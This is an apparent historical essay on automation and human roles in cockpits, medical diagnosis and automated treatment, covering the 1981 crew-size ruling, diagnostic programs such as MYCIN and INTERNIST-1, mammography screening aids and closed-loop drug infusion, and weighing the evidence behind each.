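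ALPA and the flight engineers' union wanted three people in the cockpit. They argued that a third would watch for other aircraft, catch errors, deal with distractions, and help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers, airlines and some other pilots replied that automation had removed the third person's work, and that somebody with little to do would distract the other two. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) observed in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* that individual pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

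### What the evidence could settle

The task force collected 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of them. The rates were:

| Accidents | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
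| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and most of it came from passengers and crew hurt by turbulence on Boeing 747s, which has little to do with the number of pilots. For crew-related accidents, which crew size looks safer depends on whether accidents are counted per departure or per hour. Judging from the figures, flights with three crew lasted about 1.8 hours on average and those with two about 0.9. Crew-related accidents happen mostly during take-off and landing, and short flights have more take-offs and landings per hour, so the task force preferred to count accidents per departure.

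None of the 74 investigations had considered crew size as a cause. The 737, which flew with both sizes of crew, might have given a fairer comparison, but five years of records on broken flight rules included only eight crew-related cases involving that aircraft.

Some evidence favoured crews of three. Crews of two reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often. When crews of three reported a near-collision that they had seen coming in time to evade, the third person had spotted the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is about what one would expect if all three looked out equally well, even though the third had the worst view. But pilots made these reports voluntarily and nobody verified them, so the task force did not base a conclusion on them. Other evidence favoured crews of two. In 12 approach and landing accidents involving crews of three, the third person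 had warned the pilot about the flight path only twice.

The two sides also disagreed about how to measure workload. McDonnell Douglas, the DC-9-80's manufacturer, had listed the actions that each phase of flight required and compared the time they took with the time available. This method counts physical actions, and the company conceded that it misses mental work. A pilot who goes from steering to watching a computer steer has less to do by this measure, however hard he is concentrating. Dekker and Woods made much the same point about automation twenty years later.

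The company and the FAA had also run a "mini-airline", in which their own pilots flew busy routes for three days at a time with staged equipment failures. The pilots unanimously judged that a crew of two was enough. ALPA replied that these pilots had made many errors even though their workload was never high. It wanted ordinary airline pilots to fly the same difficult scenarios in a simulator, in crews of two and of three.

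Nobody tested whether crews of three were safer than crews of two. The FAA believed that the law allowed it only to accept or reject the design a manufacturer submitted, and that it could therefore ask whether a crew of two was safe, but not whether a crew of three would be safer. McLucas and colleagues rejected such a test because they thought that differences in training, procedures and personality would hide any effect of crew size.

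On 2 July 1981 they ruled unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, that the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 could potentially be as safe with two, and that safety did not justify a third crew member. They also concluded that aircraft with two crew were "at least as safe" as those with three. This goes slightly further than their data, which showed no reliable difference but included so few accidents that a modest benefit from a third person could easily have gone unnoticed. The ruling is easier to defend as a decision about the burden of proof, because two-pilot jets had made more than 19 million departures with a good record and the unions could not show that a third person would improve it.

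### Professions and costs

The task force refused to attribute the dispute to job security on one side and profit on the other. That seems fair, since ALPA accepted that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary. But neither side was impartial. The unions objected to two-person crews in the new jets but not in some new propeller airliners that would fly in the same airspace. A third salary on every flight was a large cost for the airlines. Hamilton (2026) describes labour savings as a main reason they wanted a two-person 767, along with the chance to use the same pilots on the 757. Boeing had to rework 767s it had already built for three-person crews.

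The same aircraft could still have a different number of crew elsewhere. Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three* reports that the airline Ansett ordered its 767s with three crew seats even though Boeing was preparing a two-crew version. People in other professions also defended their roles. Sailors opposed Minorsky's automatic steering, Apollo's commanders all took over from the automatic landing, and many doctors resisted diagnostic programs.

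Union contracts kept a third crew member in the cockpit of some 737s for more than a decade after the FAA decided that two were enough, but the flight engineer eventually disappeared from new airliners.

### Crew rules in 2026

The dispute is now about the second pilot. Manufacturers and some airlines have explored "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. European and American rules still require at least two pilots on airliners. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that nobody could adequately show that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two with current cockpits. Its concerns included that a lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, and would have no second pilot checking their actions.

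The simulator comparison that ALPA wanted in 1981 has now been done, but for smaller crews. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by NASA and the FAA that compared three crew arrangements, from the normal two pilots down to one. Pilots flying alone had a much higher workload and rated safety lower, although they coped with the failures the experimenters introduced. These results apply to cockpits designed for two pilots, so they don't rule out flying alone in a cockpit designed for it.

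ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) opposes any reduction in cockpit crew, and the International Transport Workers' Federation has joined a campaign against it (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). EASA is working on specific requirements for AI in aviation, including the cockpit (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). One pilot may still fly some small jets, but in September 2026 the FAA withdrew an authorisation for single-pilot flights in some Cessna Citations, citing safety and widespread noncompliance with the previous conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

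In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. While drafting the code, IMO delegates agreed that every ship it covers must have a human master, who need not be aboard but must be able to intervene. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, and The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026) gives 2032 as the target for a binding version. Until a binding version takes effect, the country where a ship is registered decides how many people it must carry. Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry has shifted its attention from ships with nobody in charge to ships that people supervise from aboard or ashore.

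## How did diagnostic programs fit into a doctor's decision?

The designers of hospital programs in the 1970s meant them only to advise doctors, whereas in aviation people argued about whether a machine could replace a crew member. A doctor examined the patient, gave the findings to the computer, read its conclusion and decided what to do. Designers still had to choose how much of the reasoning the computer would do and persuade busy doctors to use it.

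### Bayes' rule for abdominal pain

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, wanted to improve the diagnosis of sudden abdominal pain. An inflamed appendix can burst if the surgeon waits. But about half the patients on his unit turned out to have "non-specific" pain, for which nobody found a cause, and operating on them was usually a mistake.

His group's program used records of past patients. A doctor filled in a form with the patient's symptoms and signs, such as where the pain had started. The computer stored how often each finding occurred in each of seven conditions, including appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and non-specific pain. It combined these figures using Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of a disease as evidence comes in.

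Here is an invented example with only two possibilities, appendicitis and everything else. Suppose that a quarter of patients have appendicitis. Pain that has moved to the lower right occurs in 70% of them and in 30% of other patients. Tense stomach muscles occur in 60% of them and in 20% of others. For a patient with both findings, the computer multiplies:

appendicitis: 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.105

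anything else: 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.045

The probability of appendicitis is then 0.105/(0.105 + 0.045) = 0.70.

Multiplying this way assumes that the findings are independent, meaning that among patients with the same condition, those with one finding are no more likely to have the other. But symptoms often occur together. In the example, moving pain alone would raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.44. If tense muscles nearly always accompanied moving pain, they would add little new evidence and the correct probability would be close to 0.44, but the program would still print 0.70.

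During 1971 the Leeds group compared the program with the hospital's surgeons on 304 patients. Hasman's commentary on the trial says the group chose abdominal pain because it is common, it has few likely causes, and an operation often reveals the true one. The researchers gave the program the findings that a registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded when he first saw the patient. They kept the computer's answer from the surgeons so that it would not affect treatment.

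The computer's most probable diagnosis was right in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior surgeon to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%, even though he often came hours later, when the signs were clearer. The computer identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis. If surgeons had followed it blindly, they would have done six unnecessary operations for suspected appendicitis. They actually did more than twenty, and they also kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for over eight hours.

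These results show what the program could do with a registrar's findings at the hospital where its designers worked, but not whether a doctor who saw its advice would decide better. The program could not be used in two cases because the doctors disagreed about the patient's findings, and another eight patients had conditions that were not on its list. De Dombal's group compared the program to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard.

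### How much did the computer add?

The trial that put the advice in front of doctors was much larger. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied 16,737 patients at eight British hospitals. They recorded 4,075 cases before the system arrived and 12,662 while doctors were using it, on small computers such as the Commodore PET. The program now compared each patient with 6,000 others from 13 countries. The main results were:

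| Measure | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already burst at operation, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery | 313 a year | 174 a year |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily have been chance, but the other improvements were too large for that. Part of the gain in first diagnoses came from doctors leaving fewer of them blank, since a blank counted as an error. The share of patients for whom the first doctor wrote no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. Firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common.

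A before-and-after comparison cannot show what caused the change, because the doctors had received several things at once: a form listing the findings to look for, a computer that analysed them and, in some places, regular reports on how often they had been right. Adams and colleagues therefore divided 112 doctors at four of the hospitals into groups that all used the form, some with the computer, the feedback or both. With the form alone, correct first diagnoses rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With the form and the computer, they reached 64.8%. Doctors who had all three averaged at least 68% at every hospital.

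On these figures, the form, which didn't need a computer, produced a little more than half of the 19-point gain. It probably worked by making inexperienced doctors check everything relevant before reaching a conclusion. Adams and colleagues also thought the whole package had motivated junior doctors to do the work properly.

The remaining eight points came with the computer, but may be due more to what doctors learned from using it than to its advice on each patient. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared methods of support at two hospitals, with 12,506 patients. Doctors who used the form and got live advice did better than those with the form alone. Doctors who used the form and had studied with a computer teaching package, but got no live advice, did at least as well as those who got it.

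In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) called many of the studies biased and badly designed. He attributed much of the benefit to structured forms and some of it to feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on those. Sutton also tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals (*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, 1989). The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, and the doctors were right in 65%.

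That is far below 91.8%. Even in the multicentre study, the computer was right only 68.2% of the time when the patient had a condition on its list and the doctor had run the case. A program that relies on recorded findings will do worse if the people recording them are less skilled or use words differently, and the later studies involved more junior doctors. Optimistic testing also seems to explain part of the difference. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) pooled studies of this and similar tools, and found that they looked considerably more accurate when researchers tested them where they had been developed, and also when the developers did the testing.

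Liu and colleagues found only one sound trial of what such tools did for patients. It covered 5,193 patients and randomly assigned doctors to four groups, three of which had some form of decision support. Doctors without support admitted 42.8% of their patients to hospital, compared with 34.2% to 38.5% for doctors with it. The trial found no difference in burst appendixes or unnecessary operations, the outcomes with the most striking results in 1986. The evidence suggests that the system helped junior doctors to diagnose and to send the right people home, but its effect on surgery remains unproven. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the computer.

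### Why hospitals stopped using it

Of the 76 doctors in the multicentre study who answered a survey, about 94% wanted the system to be more widely available and only four objected on principle, though 30% said it took too long when they were busy. Yet of the seven health districts in north-west England that tried the program in the late 1980s, only two were still using it routinely after a year. Clyma and Lancaster (1993) interviewed the people involved for *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* and blamed a lack of support from consultants (senior hospital doctors), the negative attitude of junior doctors, and too little clerical help.

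The eight hospitals in the 1986 study had been better supplied with all of these. A consultant surgeon usually led the project, and research assistants ran the computer for about 30% of eligible cases. Without an assistant, a junior doctor had to fill in a form and type it into a slow machine during a busy shift, for advice that her consultant might not value. These practical obstacles were enough to end the system's use, though some doctors surely also disliked the idea of a diagnosing computer.

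### MYCIN's rules

Bayes' rule needs figures for how often each finding occurs in each disease. At Stanford University, Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues were working on a problem for which they had few such figures: choosing antibiotics for serious infections. A doctor often has to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism. In the 1970s they built MYCIN, an expert system that worked from several hundred rules supplied by specialists. One of them reads roughly as follows:

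If the organism does not hold the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain, is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly the rule supports its conclusion. If a different rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5, MYCIN combines them:

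0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The second rule removes half of the doubt left by the first. More evidence in favour therefore always raises the total but never takes it past 1, and the order of the rules makes no difference. If the doctor was unsure of a finding, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by her confidence in the finding, so a rule worth 0.6 contributed only 0.3 if her confidence was 0.5.

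A certainty factor is not a probability, and the formula leaves out how common an organism is unless the specialist allowed for that in the 0.6. Like the Leeds program, it can also count related evidence more than once, so two rules based on much the same evidence still raise the total to 0.8. Rule writers could partly avoid this by putting related findings into a single rule, as in the example above.

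MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could do so, then for rules that could establish their conditions, and so on until it reached a fact that only the doctor could supply, when it printed a question. In a session preserved by SAILDART (1981), an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, the doctor reports that the patient has had a persistent headache or similar symptoms and has shown signs such as a stiff neck. MYCIN then associates the samples of spinal fluid with meningitis and prints its eighteenth question.

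A doctor who wondered why MYCIN had asked a question could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule it was trying to apply, and if she typed WHY again, it displayed the rule that needed the result. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. A specialist who disagreed with a rule could correct it using a companion program, TEIRESIAS. In a 1981 survey by Randy Teach and Shortliffe, doctors ranked the ability to explain advice as the most important feature of a diagnostic program.

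These explanations were faithful, since the computer displayed the rule it was using. But a rule could explain the medicine poorly, as William Clancey discovered when he tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) reports that Clancey found the rules hard to teach from because they mixed facts about disease with instructions about what to do next.

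### A blind test

MYCIN was difficult to judge because specialists disagree about antibiotics. An earlier evaluation had also not hidden which recommendations came from the computer. Yu, Fagan and colleagues corrected this in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. Each case had ten prescriptions: the treatment the patient had received, and recommendations from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all of them without knowing who had written which or that a computer was involved.

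The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, an average of 55.5% of the Stanford specialists', and 30% of the student's. MYCIN never failed to cover an organism that needed treatment. The patients' own doctors also covered every such organism, but did so by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, more than any of the nine human prescribers. The best specialist received 50, and ten cases are too few to make that difference meaningful. The results do give good support to the more cautious conclusion that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists at a leading hospital when given written summaries of hard cases. The low scores overall also show how much the raters disagreed. In one case they split evenly over MYCIN's choice of penicillin. Four had prescribed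 the same drug themselves, and the other four rated it unacceptable.

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Yu and colleagues had listed what they still did not know: whether practising doctors would accept it, how it would affect patients, what it would cost, and what its legal implications were. There were also practical obstacles. MYCIN ran on a large shared research computer and had no connection to patients' records, so somebody had to type in facts that the hospital already had. It covered only a few kinds of infection, and a doctor had to suspect one of them before she had any reason to use it. For a doctor with a very sick patient, a long session at a terminal was hard to justify when a colleague nearby could suggest a prescription in a minute.

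### The Greek Oracle

INTERNIST-1 was developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s. Its designers chose to cover all of internal medicine instead of a small part, according to the introduction to a reprint of Miller, Pople and Myers's paper, *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. Jack Myers, whom the best clinicians consulted on their hardest cases, supplied the medical knowledge. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, designed the reasoning, and Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student.

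They first tried to have the computer reason from the causes of disease, but the running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. They then turned to disease profiles, lists of about 85 findings each. Each finding had an *evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, for how strongly it suggests the disease, and a *frequency*, from 1 to 5, for how often people with the disease have it. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever has an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4. Most of these patients have a fever, but so do people with many other illnesses, so a fever alone does not suggest alcoholic hepatitis.

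The program gave each disease points for the patient's findings that the disease explained. It subtracted points for expected findings that the patient lacked and for important findings that the disease didn't explain. It then prompted for more information to distinguish between the leading candidates. After selecting one disease, it set aside the findings that disease explained and repeated the process on the rest, so it could diagnose several illnesses in one patient.

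In 1982 the designers tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult published cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25 of them, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in print found 35. The test also exposed gaps in what the program could represent, such as how an illness had unfolded. Miller explains that the entries for a patient whose appendicitis had developed over a few hours and one with long-standing Crohn's disease were almost the same, differing only in whether the pain was "acute" or "chronic". Pople began a more sophisticated version, but Myers, who had already put in ten years of work, said the new one would need another person-century from him.

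A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, type in the result, and wait. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) blamed this arrangement for part of the field's disappointing progress. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor brings all the data to the computer, as a Greek might have brought a question to Delphi, and waits passively for the answer.

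Miller's group objected to the oracle model only partly because of time. The model assumes that a doctor with a hard case has lost the ability to diagnose it, which they saw rarely happens. The doctor has usually narrowed the problem and is stuck on one part of it. She also knows things about the patient that nobody has typed in, and can tell when a line of questioning has become irrelevant. A program that takes over the whole problem wastes what she knows. Licklider had made a related argument in 1960 for leaving the judgement to people.

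Miller and Fred Masarie kept Myers's disease profiles and built a different program for the personal computer around them, called Quick Medical Reference (QMR). It gave doctors a set of tools to choose from. A doctor could look up which diseases resemble gout, or which complications to check for in diabetes. She could enter a few puzzling findings and see what would explain them together. In one example, fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and mild anaemia produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. She could also propose a diagnosis herself and have QMR list the findings that fitted it, those that were missing, and those worth checking next. Each of these took a few seconds to a few minutes.

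This was a better division of labour, but the gain in accuracy was modest. In 1999 Charles Friedman and his colleagues gave difficult cases to 216 medical students, junior doctors and faculty members, who listed possible diagnoses before and after consulting QMR or a similar program called Iliad. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after.

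A company began selling QMR in 1990, but sales eventually faltered. Miller suspects that doctors received too little training. Even capable doctors could not use the program productively after a one-hour lecture, and needed to work through their own problems with an experienced user. Simpler tools fared better. Miller (1994) wrote in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that although no single diagnostic system was widely used, diagnostic systems in general, many of them simple, had become ubiquitous.

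### Marks on a mammogram

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for breast X-rays avoided most of the problems that had held back MYCIN and QMR. The computer took its data from the image, so the radiologist had nothing to type. She usually read the mammogram alone first, then switched on the computer's marks, which showed possible tumours and specks of calcium. She looked again at those places and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The marks were meant to help her find what she had overlooked. She was not supposed to dismiss her own suspicion because the computer hadn't marked it, though automation bias can make an unmarked image seem safer than it is.

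American regulators approved CAD in 1998, and it spread quickly. Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted CAD in that period. At those seven, NEJM Clinician reports, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared (specificity) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. That is 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 of these women. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, biopsies increased by 19.7% while the rate of cancer detection stayed the same.

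The rarity of cancer helps explain this. Fenton's data included about one case for every 183 mammograms. Even if the software had put only one mark on each examination, a radiologist would have had to dismiss well over a hundred false marks for every true one, and each false mark could have led to the recall of a healthy woman.

The study was limited in that only seven facilities adopted CAD, and radiologists may have needed time to learn to use it. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports an opposing study by Gromet, in which CAD helped a single radiologist find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. Fenton wanted larger studies, but in Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* he regretted that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits.

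In Britain and much of Europe, two people read each mammogram. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues tested whether CAD could replace one of them in a trial with 31,057 women at three English centres, published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Most of the women had their mammograms read both ways, by two readers and by one reader with CAD. Two readers detected 199 of the 227 cancers in this group, and one reader with CAD detected 198. The reader with CAD recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

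Gilbert's result is compatible with Fenton's. Fenton's team studied what happened when ordinary American clinics added CAD to their existing routine, whereas Gilbert's compared CAD with a second reader in a controlled trial. Because Gilbert's trial had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, it cannot show how many of the 198 cancers a reader would have found alone. It does show that a health service short of radiologists could have replaced the second reader with CAD, with about five extra recalls per 1,000 women.

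The software in both studies looked for features that engineers had largely chosen by hand. In Sweden, the MASAI trial tested a system based on deep learning. Like the older software, it marked suspicious areas, but it also scored every mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises the results the team had published by 2025. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and screening detected 29% more cancers without an increase in false positives.

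Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. A better measure is the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include the ones that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported this number for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

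ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference in later cancers as a 12% reduction. The trial does not establish that, because its margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. What it does establish is that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and that it found a larger share of cancers with much less work for radiologists.

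So the new system avoided the false alarms that Fenton's team had found with the old one. Better image recognition is an obvious reason, but the work was also organised differently. American clinics had added computer marks to every mammogram and left the rest of the routine alone, while the Swedish programme had a radiologist read every mammogram and used the computer to decide which ones needed a second reader. Mammograms in the AI group got both risk scores and marks, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

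## What did clinicians do when a machine gave the treatment?

If a doctor ignored MYCIN's prescription, the patient would not receive it. From about 1950, a few hospitals tried machines that gave the treatment themselves and continued unless somebody stopped them. The staff set the machine's target, watched the patient, and took over if the machine couldn't control the treatment adequately.

### Anaesthesia by brain waves

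At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, Reginald Bickford and the anaesthetist Albert Faulconer built a machine that controlled anaesthesia using the patient's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. This activity falls as anaesthesia deepens. *The Quest for Anesthetic Depth* (Spittler, Bacon and Perkins, 2002) describes how the machine worked. Two electrodes on the scalp picked up the voltage, and a circuit added it up over time and converted the total into pulses. Each pulse made a syringe pump give one small dose. The pump therefore gave doses in quick succession when the brain was active, and less often as the drug took effect.

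The anaesthetist set the gain, the number of doses given for a certain amount of activity, but this did not fix the depth of anaesthesia. The patient settled at the depth where doses arrived as fast as the body cleared the drug, so at the same gain, a patient who cleared it quickly would stay more lightly anaesthetised. Minorsky had found the same kind of lasting error in a ship steered only by its deviation from course in a steady wind. On Bickford's machine, the anaesthetist had to correct the error by adjusting the gain.

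The machine kept animals anaesthetised for two or three days without human help. In 1950 the Mayo group reported on 50 patients who had major abdominal surgery. They wrote that the EEG showed a change in the depth of anaesthesia many seconds before an anaesthetist could see it, so the machine could keep the depth steadier. A surgeon called the machine "uncanny" after watching it give a dose every few seconds with a little click.

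The machine's weakness was its signal, because the circuit could register electrical interference as brain activity and deliver more drug. Bickford and Faulconer put much of their effort into keeping interference out. The machine also had to keep patients anaesthetised deeply enough that they would not move during surgery, since muscle relaxants were not yet routine. Animal studies from decades later suggest that anaesthetics prevent movement largely by acting on the spinal cord, which scalp electrodes don't measure.

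Nobody is sure why the machine fell out of use. Spittler and colleagues suggest that it needed constant supervision and adjustment, and that muscle relaxants removed much of the need for such deep anaesthesia.

A later device, the Diprifusor, avoided the measurement problem by using a model of the body to calculate how fast to infuse the anaesthetic propofol, as Doyle, Bequette and colleagues (2011) explain in *Control in Biological Systems*. The device, on sale since 1996, uses open-loop control, and the anaesthetist supplies the feedback by watching the patient and changing the target. Closed-loop anaesthesia has also returned. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* describes a trial that used a commercial system to control a painkiller, a sedative and a muscle relaxant automatically. The trial found automatic management of fluids no worse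 than an anaesthetist's in low-risk surgery. But patients in both groups automatically received a drug to raise their blood pressure whenever it fell too low, so the anaesthetist also had automated help.

### Blood every two minutes

The University of Alabama Hospital in Birmingham had more and more patients waiting for heart surgery and too few skilled nurses to look after them. The surgeon John Kirklin and his colleagues hoped that a computer could take over part of the nurses' work. *Automated treatment of critically ill patients following operation* (Sheppard, Kouchoukos and colleagues, 1968) reports that the team used an IBM 1800 to care for 124 patients between July 1967 and March 1968. By the end of February 1973 the total was 2,750.

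Each cycle began with measurements. During the operation, surgeons left fine tubes in the two atria, the chambers where blood enters the heart. Another tube, usually in the wrist, measured arterial pressure. The computer also took in heart rate, urine output and the weight of blood draining from the chest. Reader's Digest's *computers new dimension in patient care* (1981), a popular account of the unit, reports that the computer made 50 to 100 calculations every two minutes and compared the patient's condition with criteria the surgeon had selected. If the patient was short of blood, a pump infused a measured amount. The computer checked again two minutes later and repeated the dose if necessary. When the supply ran out, the screen displayed a request for more.

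The main danger in such a loop is giving too much. The unit's doctors used the pressure in the left atrium as their guide, because it reflects how well the heart's main pumping chamber is filling. Russell, Kouchoukos and Karp (1978), in *Hemodynamic considerations in the postoperative management of the cardiovascular surgical patient*, report what happened when they gave blood to two groups of nine patients:

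| Left atrial pressure before the infusion | Heart's output before (litres per minute per square metre of body surface) | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12 mm Hg | 2.52 | 2.93 |
| Above 12 mm Hg | 2.58 | 2.41 |

Extra blood helped underfilled hearts but not those that were already full, so the doctors aimed for a pressure of 12 to 14 mm Hg. This rule was applied to thousands of patients on evidence from only 18, but many programs had even less evidence behind them. Boutros complained in *Role of computers in postoperative care* that the branching logic in intensive-care programs was "almost always unsubstantiated and unproved".

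For some other treatments, the computer only displayed recommendations. If a patient produced too little urine, the screen displayed a recommendation to give mannitol, a drug that increases urine output. The same nurse could be supervising a treatment the computer gave and deciding whether to give one it recommended.

The unit deliberately had no warning bells or lights. Nurses had to watch the screen constantly and be ready to take over by hand if the computer failed. This avoided the risk that they would rely on an alarm instead of watching, but it gave them the monitoring job that Fitts and his colleagues had thought people do badly. Reader's Digest reports a 99% success rate for the system but does not define success.

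The hospital went from 150 heart operations a year to more than 1,800. The average adult left intensive care after 16 to 24 hours, compared with three to five days under manual care. These changes can't all be credited to the computer, because the hospital had also opened a new unit and heart surgery was improving everywhere. One nurse's account of how her own work changed is more convincing. She said that before the computer, nurses barely finished one set of checks before starting the next, and had no time to talk to frightened patients as they woke up.

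Boutros thought good intensive care depended less on computers than on round-the-clock specialist doctors and enough well-trained nurses. He was probably right, but Alabama had bought its computer because it couldn't find enough well-trained nurses.

### Steps of 5%

Treating high blood pressure after heart surgery is harder to automate than replacing blood, because the dose needs continual correction both up and down. The usual drug was sodium nitroprusside, which relaxes the blood vessels within a minute or so and wears off almost as fast. *Management of postcardiotomy hypertension by microcomputer-controlled administration of sodium nitroprusside* reports that when staff adjust the dose by hand, blood pressure can swing widely and someone has to attend to it constantly. In the 1970s, the Alabama group had their computer give this drug too.

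A group in Houston published an unusually complete rule for the same drug, which they used for patients with dangerously high blood pressure. Calfee, Hammond and Kirkendall (1977), in *Effective control of blood pressure by computerized infusion of sodium nitroprusside*, had the computer read the average arterial pressure every two minutes and compare it with a target set by the staff:

| Pressure compared with the target | Change in the infusion rate |
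|---|---|
| More than 10 mm Hg above | Up 5% |
| Within 10 mm Hg | None |
| 10 to 12 mm Hg below | Down 5% |
| 13 to 24 mm Hg below | Down 10% |
| 25 mm Hg or more below | Down 10%, then stop if the next reading is as low |

Percentage changes suit this drug because patients' sensitivity to it varies as much as thirtyfold. If the infusion is lowering a patient's pressure by 60 mm Hg and the effect is roughly proportional to the dose, a 5% step changes the pressure by about 3 mm Hg, however much of the drug the patient needs. Because the rule changes the rate instead of setting it, the corrections continue as long as the pressure stays outside the band, as in Minorsky's rule for the speed of a rudder. When patients began taking tablets for their blood pressure, the computer reduced the infusion as the tablets took effect.

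Halving the infusion takes seven cuts of 10%, or about 14 minutes, which is far too long if the pressure has collapsed, so the rule also needs a separate stop condition. The computer stopped the infusion only after a second low reading, probably because a single one may be false, for instance when a nurse flushes the tube in the artery. As a result, up to four minutes could pass between a sudden fall in pressure and the stop.

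The computer also displayed a message if it had stopped the infusion, if the rate had reached a maximum, or if the rate had risen by 50% within 30 minutes. Nine upward steps in a row are enough for a 50% rise, so the message would appear after about 18 minutes if a patient wasn't responding. Without the message, the dose could double in half an hour with nobody noticing. Unlike Alabama, Houston had audible alarms at the bedside.

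The first seven patients' blood pressure stayed within 10 mm Hg of the target 82% of the time on average, and the system caused no complications. *Hypertensive crisis managed by computer-controlled infusion of sodium nitroprusside* (Hammond, Kirkendall and Calfee, 1979) later described 12 cases. Staff started each infusion by hand, chose the target and then handed control to the computer.

### Automatic against manual

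These patients had no comparison group, so the figure of 82% doesn't show whether a nurse would have done worse. Cedric Prys-Roberts and Roger Millard did compare the two methods, in patients whose pressure they lowered on purpose during ear, nose and throat surgery to reduce bleeding. Forbes (1990), in *Modeling and Control*, reports the results:

| Drug | Patients, automatic and manual | Time within 5 mm Hg of target, automatic | Time within 5 mm Hg of target, manual |
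|---|---|---|---|
| Nitroprusside | 19 and 10 | 67% | 71% |
| Isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas | 8 and 12 | 88% | 89% |

The computer was no better than the anaesthetist with either drug. Its program was far more elaborate than the Houston rule because it estimated each patient's response while it ran.

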